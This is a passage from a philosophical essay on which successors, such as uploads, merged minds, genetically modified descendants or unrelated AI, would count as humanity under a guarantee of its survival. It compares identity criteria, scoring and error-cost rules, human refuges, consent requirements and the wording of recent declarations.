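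Handfield thinks shared goods require a real connection. If unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to produce everything we hope our descendants will achieve, their success would do nothing for us. The connection has to be cultural, but it does not have to depend on our biological species. Handfield concludes that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of particular people, above all those who would otherwise be among the last.

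This explains why we might care about our successors' attitude to us, but it supports the criterion less than it first appears to, because what successors do with their inheritance seems to matter more than what they call themselves. If they restored our cathedrals and finished our mathematics, the shared goods would be just as large even if they called themselves something other than human. Burning the libraries would reduce those goods, whatever the successors called themselves. Handfield suggests that a generation whose practices were truly hateful to us might not be our cultural descendants at all.

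Many people also have no projects that need a future audience. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, points out that people graduate, marry and travel without any help from future generations, and doubts that someone who delivers the mail cares about leaving a trace that lasts thousands of years. Trisel also quotes the economist Lester Thurow, who decided that he did not care whether mankind lasted for another tiny fraction of Earth's history or for three times its length. A survival guarantee is for mail carriers as well as novelists, so its purpose cannot be only to provide an audience for our work.

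Other reasons can outweigh Handfield's. Far in the future, when conditions are certain to be grim everywhere, each generation might still want successors for its own sake, even though, from an impartial view, it would be better if those wretched lives never began.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Williams defends a broader attachment in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Critics say that favoring human beings because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Williams replies by distinguishing what matters to the universe from what matters to us, a distinction Finneron-Burns borrows from him. He argues that our activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view.

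Williams imagines the arrival of aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They might conclude that the universe would be better without us, or offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He compares people who resist them to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against a stronger one. Williams thinks we already have the ethical idea involved, which Grau quotes as "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species". He thought the remaining question would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

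Peter Singer answers that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater misery, but he would reject the tribal instinct if one did. Neither philosopher can refute the other without assuming what is in dispute. Williams's position suits a survival guarantee better, though, because a guarantor has already promised to take humanity's side.

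Williams also says that when we hear human beings are trapped in a burning building, that fact alone is enough to send us to the rescue. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, put a permanently unconscious human being in one room and a kindly extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person in another. They think you must save the extraterrestrial, but they find it plausible that you may save the human if the human is a person too. They suggest that this preference rests on the cultural and biological history in which human beings developed their capacities together. They think that history provides only weak reasons, which apply once we have met our more stringent duties to persons of every kind.

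If loyalty depends on shared history, a successor's claim to that history can be true or false. Edited descendants share our history up to the point where the editing began, and uploads, if they are the people who were scanned, have lived through some of it. An AI trained on our books has learned about the history but was not part of it. Immigrants can adopt a past they had no part in, but they do so by joining a nation that already exists and whose members accept them. A woman born in Hanoi can become an American and speak of "our" Civil War, and most Americans would not find it odd. If all the Americans died and strangers moved into their houses and raised their flag, the strangers' pride in Gettysburg would not mean that the nation had survived.

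Sauchelli objects to Finneron-Burns that kinship needs a further reason, and the same objection applies to loyalty. Shared history and projects are the best candidates for that reason, but both are facts about how successors are connected to us, and people can feel kinship or loyalty without being connected in these ways. Sauchelli adds that an AI system might deserve moral recognition without being one of us, as some animals do. A guarantor can therefore reject a sincere claim to be human and still owe the claimant protection.

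### Made to order

Suppose a company replaces everyone with minds designed to believe they are human. They cry at war memorials and celebrate the anniversary of the moon landing. Humanity has survived by the self-identification criterion. The minds may be entirely sincere, but their sincerity is poor evidence of survival because the company chose their beliefs and wanted them to count as human.

Developers already influence how AI systems describe themselves. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution describes Claude as a new kind of entity, different from humans but shaped by human civilization, that need not feel like an outsider to it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's endorsement of the document is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training on it affects the endorsement.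 The same would be true if the constitution said that Claude was human. Leaving the subject out of training would not produce a neutral answer, because a model that has only learned to continue human writing will often speak as a person.

The criterion can also wrongly exclude people who are clearly human. Suppose that by 2500 everyone on Earth has joined a religious movement which teaches that "humanity" was a cruel and wasteful stage of history that has ended. They still have our genes, diseases and family relationships, and a doctor from 2026 could treat them without noticing anything unusual, yet under the criterion humanity would be extinct. Such exclusion could also be dangerous, since a government could bully an unpopular minority into saying they are not human and then withdraw its protection.

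A modified lineage that rejects the label "human" is harder to interpret. Its members might only mean that they are not like us, just as a 16-year-old who says she is not a child does not deny that she used to be one. No word now in use is likely to last ten thousand years without changing its sound or meaning, so their rejection of this one should not count for much. Asking whether they consider the people who built our cities their ancestors would reveal more.

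Two groups might also each claim to be the only true humanity. Uploads might say that humanity is a kind of mind and that people with bodies are a primitive remnant, while people with bodies might say that uploads are recordings of the dead. A guarantor who believed everything both groups said would have to conclude that both were human and that neither was. Self-identification can give a group some authority over what it is, but not over what others are. Similarly, under the UN declaration, a people's right to determine its own membership does not extend to other peoples. The guarantor can therefore give weight to what each group says about itself and ignore what it says about the other.

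### Free and informed identification

A guarantor could try to exclude manufactured claims by counting only free and informed identification. Convention 169 uses similar words about relocation. Governments may move the peoples it covers off their land only as an exceptional measure, and normally only with their free and informed consent. If a government cannot get that consent, it may still move them after following legal procedures, including public inquiries where appropriate. A guarantor should not copy that exception, because an inquiry cannot replace a person's own identification as human.

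Informed successors would know who made them, why, and roughly what earlier humans were like. They would be free if they could deny being human without punishment and nobody had built them to be unable to deny it.

The standard cannot require that descendants came to call themselves human without being taught to, since almost everyone who believes they are human learned it from their parents and never considered an alternative. Suppose trainers tell 100 copies of an AI that they are human and another 100 that they are not. If 97 of the first group and 2 of the second later call themselves human, the answer came from the training. But children brought up to think of themselves as French or Spanish might show a similar split, and no one concludes that their nationality is fake.

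A more useful test would be to see how successors respond to evidence against their answer about whether they are human. A man who finds out at 40 that he was adopted will probably change his view of his ancestry but not of who his family is, and he can explain why. Examiners could show successors their own design documents, including any memo on the advantages of having them feel human, and see how they respond. If no discovery could change their answer, their designers probably fixed it in advance.

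Designers who knew about this test could train successors to go through thoughtful doubt and then reaffirm that they were human. Examiners would therefore need the complete training records and, ideally, some copies of the successors that the designers had not trained this way. For the modified lineage, the records would be ten thousand years of schoolbooks and family conversations.

Even a perfect test would show only that the successors were sincere and well informed. Anna Anderson maintained for about 60 years that she was Anastasia, the youngest daughter of the last tsar, and some people who had known the family believed her. DNA tests in 1994 showed that she was not. Unlike being a tsar's daughter, belonging to a people depends partly on what its members believe. But belief alone is not enough under Convention 169, whose criteria also include descent, institutions and conditions of life.

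The table gives a reasonable guess at what each group would say about the test cases.

| Case | Successors' own view | Present people's view in advance | Unmodified neighbors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations | Human | Human | Human |
| Uploaded population | Human, since they remember having bodies | Divided | No neighbors left after the year of scanning |
| Merged mind | Probably human, if nobody designed it to say otherwise | Divided | No neighbors left if everyone joined |
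| Modified lineage | Depends on what each generation taught the next | Depends on the description they hear | No neighbors left unless some people refused editing |
| Unrelated AI | Depends on its training | Mostly not human | No neighbors left, because it has replaced everyone |

Unmodified people would be absent from most of the cases where their opinion on whether transformed descendants count as humanity would be most useful. Anyone responsible for guaranteeing humanity's survival who wanted that opinion would have to make sure that enough people could stay as they were, without pressure to transform.

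## Combining the criteria in a guarantee

No single criterion is adequate for deciding which successors count as humanity, so a guarantor will probably have to use several. The table compares the results of applying each one. In it, the biological criterion requires descent, gradual change limits the size of each step, psychological continuity includes teaching as well as memory, human values means shared emotions and attachments, and self-identification depends on the successors' own view.

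| Case | Biological descent | Gradual change | Psychological continuity | Human values | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Uploaded population | Does not count: no living bodies | Does not count: one year is too fast | Counts if the uploads are conscious | Counts if the uploads are conscious | Counts: they remember having bodies |
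| Merged mind | Counts while the bodies live | Counts if the merger is slow | Disputed: memories survive, separate people do not | Does not count: it has nobody else to care about | Probably counts, if nobody designed it to say otherwise |
| Modified lineage | Counts: its ancestry is unbroken | Counts if each step is small | Counts if each generation teaches the next | Depends on which emotions changed | Depends on what each generation taught the next |
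| Unrelated AI | Does not count: no human ancestors | Does not count, unless it replaces people slowly | Does not count: nobody copied it from a human mind | Counts if it is conscious and cares about others | Depends on its training |

The five criteria give the same result only for ordinary generations. None rules out the modified lineage outright, which makes it the easiest of the three test cases. If the uploads are conscious, the criteria split three to two on them.

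The criteria of descent and gradual change give the same answers here, but partly because of the details of the cases. If the uploading took a century, it would meet the gradual change criterion but still fail the descent criterion.

The descent and values criteria conflict most sharply. Under the descent criterion, a merged mind with living bodies counts as surviving humanity, but conscious uploads and a conscious, affectionate AI do not. The values criterion reverses all three results. The two would also conflict over the modified lineage if its members no longer loved their children. A population can easily meet one criterion without the other, because descent concerns where successors came from and values concern what they are like.

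### Requiring several conditions at once

Finneron-Burns concludes that we should define humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". All the conditions are necessary, and each of her cases lacks at least one.

If a catastrophe left only a man and a woman who could not rebuild the population, she expects most people would wonder what the point was. She doubts anyone who works on existential risk would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. By her definition, humanity would already be extinct, because so few people would be unlikely to flourish or to continue science and culture.

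The victims of the virus lack reason. Parfit described people who think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would end progress in science, art and justice, and Finneron-Burns points out that they should find the virus just as bad as extinction. People in the world of universal misery can still reason but do not flourish, while uploads lack only human bodies. Finneron-Burns considers a future of intelligent life without humans no better than human extinction.

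This definition would be a poor basis for a guarantee, because the guarantee would lapse when people most needed it. The man and woman who survived the catastrophe would no longer count as humanity, so a guarantor who had promised only to preserve humanity would owe them nothing. A world tyrant could also end the guarantee by making everyone wretched.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this problem by treating biological survival, sufficient civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency as separate dimensions. A guarantor could promise all three. If a tyranny took over, the guarantor would have broken its promise about agency but would still have to keep the people alive.

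Sauchelli holds that a feeling of kinship is not enough by itself to justify requiring human bodies. This objection is weak when the guarantor is only keeping a promise, since people may ask for human descendants without proving that such descendants are best. It is much stronger when the guarantor uses the requirement to deny protection to uploads, who could fairly ask why lacking bodies should matter so much.

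Each extra condition also increases the chance of rejecting a genuine successor. Suppose each of the five criteria has one test, and each test independently gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If a population must pass all five, only 59 percent of genuine successors will qualify.

### Accepting any one, or one of each kind

If passing any one of those tests is enough, 41 percent of the populations that are not humanity will be counted as humanity. In practice the rule would be even weaker, because developers could choose whichever criterion was easiest to meet. For example, a company that wanted its AI to count would only have to train it to call itself human.

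A better combination requires both a link and a resemblance to us. The link could be biological descent or psychological continuity with particular humans, and the resemblance would be consciousness and attachments to others. Conscious uploads would pass because they continue the people whose brains were scanned. The unrelated AI would fail, however kind it was, because it has no link to us. The merged mind would have the link but would fail because it has no one to be attached to. The modified lineage would pass unless it had lost too much of its emotional life. Greaves and MacAskill's definition has the same structure, with moral status in place of attachments.

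This rule would also count the victims of the virus if they still loved one another, which Finneron-Burns would consider a mistake. New minds that the uploads created would need their own link, perhaps through the uploads who brought them up. Examiners would have to look for attachments in the population as a whole, because some human beings have none.

### Scoring

A guarantor could instead score successors on each criterion and add up the scores, so that one missing feature would not decide the outcome. The scores below, out of 100, are a reasonable guess for the uploaded population. The pass mark is 50.

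| Criterion | Uploads' score | Equal weights | More weight on descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| Gradual change | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Psychological continuity | 90 | 20% | 20% |
| Human values | 90 | 20% | 20% |
| Self-identification | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| **Weighted total** | | **56** | **46** |

With equal weights, the uploads count as humanity, but they no longer do if the guarantor moves 10 percentage points of weight from self-identification to descent. The legal status of eight billion people would therefore depend on a modest change that anyone who distrusts what successors claim about themselves could defend.

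Scoring also lets a high mark on one criterion make up for a complete failure on another. An AI with no human ancestry could replace people slowly enough to score 100 on gradual change, score 80 on values, and call itself human because of its training. Its total would be 56 with equal weights and 46 with the other set, the same as the uploads' totals, even though the uploads may be the people we know and this AI has no such connection to anyone.

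Scores are more useful for showing which verdicts depend on the weights. If each weight can be anything from 10 to 30 percent, the uploads' total ranges from 37 to 75, so reasonable people could disagree about whether uploads count as surviving humanity. Ordinary generations score 100 whatever the weights are.

### Weighing the two errors

Whichever rule a guarantor adopts, it may be unsure whether a population meets it. Let *p* be the probability that the successors count as humanity, *A* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Accepting them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, because acceptance is a mistake only if they do not count. Refusing them has an expected cost of *pR*. Acceptance is therefore the better choice when

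(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, or equivalently *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent. With *A* = 99 and *R* = 1, it is 99 percent.

Caviola and Saad give a probability of 88 percent that conscious brain simulations are possible at all. Even if the probability that the uploads count as surviving humanity were that high, a guarantor should accept them only if wrongly accepting them would be less than about seven times as bad as wrongly refusing them.

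This formula suits doubts about facts, such as whether the uploads are conscious. It is less suited to doubts about what "humanity" means, because the guarantor partly chooses where to draw that boundary. A guarantor should settle the wording first and then estimate how likely the successors are to fit it.

The main reason to set *A* high is that a false acceptance can lead to a permanent loss. If a guarantor wrongly accepts the uploads and lets the last biological people die out, nobody will be left to start again. Shkrob formalizes this asymmetry in a framework for succession, where a lineage with no descendants at one stage has none at any later stage, but a wrongful exclusion may be corrected later through a descendant of whatever was excluded. The loss becomes permanent only when the lineage dies out, so a guarantor who discovered the mistake while a million biological people were still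 alive could change course.

A false refusal can be permanent too. If the law treats uploads as files, whoever owns the files can delete them, and correcting the law later would not bring them back. Refusal also harms people who want to change. Some want a transformation for its own sake. Torres discusses the investor Peter Thiel, who wants people to be able to transform their bodies and minds radically, and who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Others do not want to die. If uploading preserved people, delaying it by one year could lead to nearly 55 million avoidable deaths at the present death rate.

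Under a 99 percent threshold, any theory that rules out uploads is also enough to reject them if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being right. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues from idealism, which takes consciousness to be more basic than matter. In its version, only living things are conscious, and uploading a mind is as impossible as moving a landscape by copying the map. Idealism is a minority position, but a guarantor who gave this argument a 2 percent chance of being right could never accept the uploads, because no test of their behavior could refute it.

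One way to avoid this deadlock is to make false acceptance less harmful. If unmodified people survive alongside the uploads, humanity will continue even if the uploads don't count. Suppose this reduces *A* from 99 to 4. The threshold then falls to 80 percent, so a probability of 88 percent is enough.

### Keeping an unmodified population

*Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes reserving the Earth or the whole solar system for humans forever. It argues that people cannot think clearly about what should fill the rest of the universe while they fear for their own lives, and that a guaranteed refuge would remove most of this fear. The refuge would take up only a small share of the available space, since there may be a septillion (10²⁴) star systems within reach. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AI systems, adds that preserving humanity leaves open the chance of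 discovering later why advanced biological life is worth keeping.

It is doubtful whether more powerful successors would respect the refuge. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes the coexistence view, on which posthumans and humans live side by side, from the replacement view, on which posthumans take our place. Torres considers coexistence totally implausible. Torres argues that unmodified people would not last long, because they would be useless to posthumans but would keep consuming resources that posthumans wanted.

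Weak groups can sometimes survive without being useful to stronger ones. Brazil, for example, sets aside land for isolated peoples of the Amazon who contribute nothing to its economy. But illegal miners and loggers move in when the state stops guarding that land, so the example partly supports Torres.

*Eigenism* (2026) suggests that successors would have a selfish reason to protect us. A powerful mind will eventually be out of date too, and by looking after its predecessors it strengthens a custom that it may one day need. This reasoning could work among successors who expect others to overtake them, but it would have little effect on one that expected to keep improving itself and stay ahead forever, the kind unmodified people would have most reason to fear.

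A refuge "for humans and humans only" would still need a definition of humanity, because someone would have to decide whether a resident who had edited her children's genes could stay. The definition could safely be narrow, because if her family were wrongly refused, they would lose their home in the refuge but keep their legal protection elsewhere.

It would be harder to keep people there. Children born in the refuge would not have chosen it, and a guarantor who stopped them from leaving would be running a prison. If they were free to go, the refuge might slowly empty. Suppose it starts with 50 million people, and departures exceed births and returns by 2 percent of the population each year. Half would be gone after 34 years, and only about 5,000 would remain after 450 years. A guarantor could make life in the refuge more attractive or help people have more children, but neither would be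 certain to work.

Even a full refuge might give its people little say in the future. One commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes a success in which humanity survives from one in which it also keeps control of the future, and a refuge secures only survival. Another warns against dividing control by giving everyone a share of the universe, because a tiny minority could use its share for something almost everyone else abhorred, such as torturing copies of a politician. A guarantor who promised agency as well as survival would have to give the refuge some influence over what happened outside it.

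### Requiring consent

A guarantor could also forbid any irreversible transition until present people have given informed consent. Whether uploads are really humanity would be less pressing if everyone had understood the doubts and agreed to go ahead. Their consent would not make extinction count as survival, but people can release a guarantor from a promise made to them.

Consent has to be an explicit decision. Critch and Krueger point out that human extinction could be willful, in the sense that people could have prevented it at every point but never did. They leave this possibility aside, but it matters here because failing to stop something is not the same as agreeing to it. People might gradually take up uploading because employers preferred to hire uploads, without ever deciding that the biological species should end.

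The number of people who must agree is hard to set. Requiring unanimity would give each of eight billion people a veto, while a simple majority could impose uploading on nearly four billion people who voted against it. Letting each person decide about her own brain solves most of the problem, but the last few people with bodies would be deciding for the species as well as for themselves. A guarantor could let individuals choose freely until the unmodified population fell to, say, 10 million, and then require a worldwide vote before it fell any further. People who wanted to change after that would have to wait for the result, unlike those who changed earlier.

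Later generations cannot vote on whether to upload everyone, although they will live with the outcome. If voters refuse, their grandchildren can still accept, but they cannot go back if the scanners have destroyed every brain. This is a good reason to refuse for the time being when people are unsure. It does not justify a permanent ban, which would bind later generations to the fears of people long dead. A refusal could expire after 25 years unless the people alive then renewed it, though even a temporary refusal would be final for anyone who died waiting.

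Consent works less well for slow changes such as those in the modified lineage. Each edit might be reversible when parents make it, so no single edit would require a vote. A cumulative limit could require one once descendants had changed by 20 percent. But the voters would already be 20 percent different from the people who made the rule, and they might not find the change worrying.

### Wording from 2025 and 2026

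Recent public commitments still leave "humanity" undefined. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects in its preamble that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Neither the preamble nor the principles explain what would count as altering humanity. Taken literally, the phrase could cover the modified lineage, and perhaps even a heritable cure for a genetic disease.

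The principles also oppose legal personhood for AI systems and call on AI to identify itself as artificial and non-human. If an upload counted as an AI system, an uploaded person could not own a house and would have to identify as non-human, even to family. The declaration does not settle whether uploads are AI systems. Its vagueness may have helped such different organizations agree, but a guarantor would have to add a definition before applying it to successors.

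Two of the principles resemble the consent design. One would require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming society, and the other would prohibit AI development that irreversibly limits people's agency over their future. Because both concern AI, they would not clearly apply to genetic editing.

Some recent academic definitions are more specific about what survival requires. Sauchelli quotes a 2025 paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which "not surviving" covers extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy. A guarantee of survival in this sense would protect people against far more than a guarantee against extinction in Sienicki and Sienicki's narrow sense. But before applying it to uploads, a guarantor would still have to decide whether uploads are the ones who have to survive.

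A guarantee that mentioned only AI would also miss some routes to replacement. Torres argues that the term "AI successionism" draws attention to AI systems that would displace us, while many people in Silicon Valley hope to become the successors by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Even if Torres is wrong about how many of them want the biological species to disappear, a treaty that banned replacement by AI systems might not prevent the whole population from uploading, so a guarantee should cover both.

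Wording that dealt with most of these problems might run as follows:

- A self-sustaining population of *Homo sapiens* will continue to exist and govern itself, and its members will be free to leave.
- Other successors also count as humanity if they are conscious, have a link by descent or psychological continuity to particular human beings, and live as separate people who care about one another.
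- Nobody may make a change that would end the population of *Homo sapiens* unless the people alive at the time have agreed to it in an informed vote.

If the uploads turned out not to be conscious, the guarantee would still hold, because *Homo sapiens* would still exist. A merged mind would not count as humanity's survival, but people could form one as long as enough others stayed out. An unrelated AI would not count either, though other laws could protect it.

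The clauses could still conflict. If everyone voted to keep the unmodified population but nobody wanted to belong to it, the guarantor would have to break either the promise that the population would continue or the promise that its members could leave.
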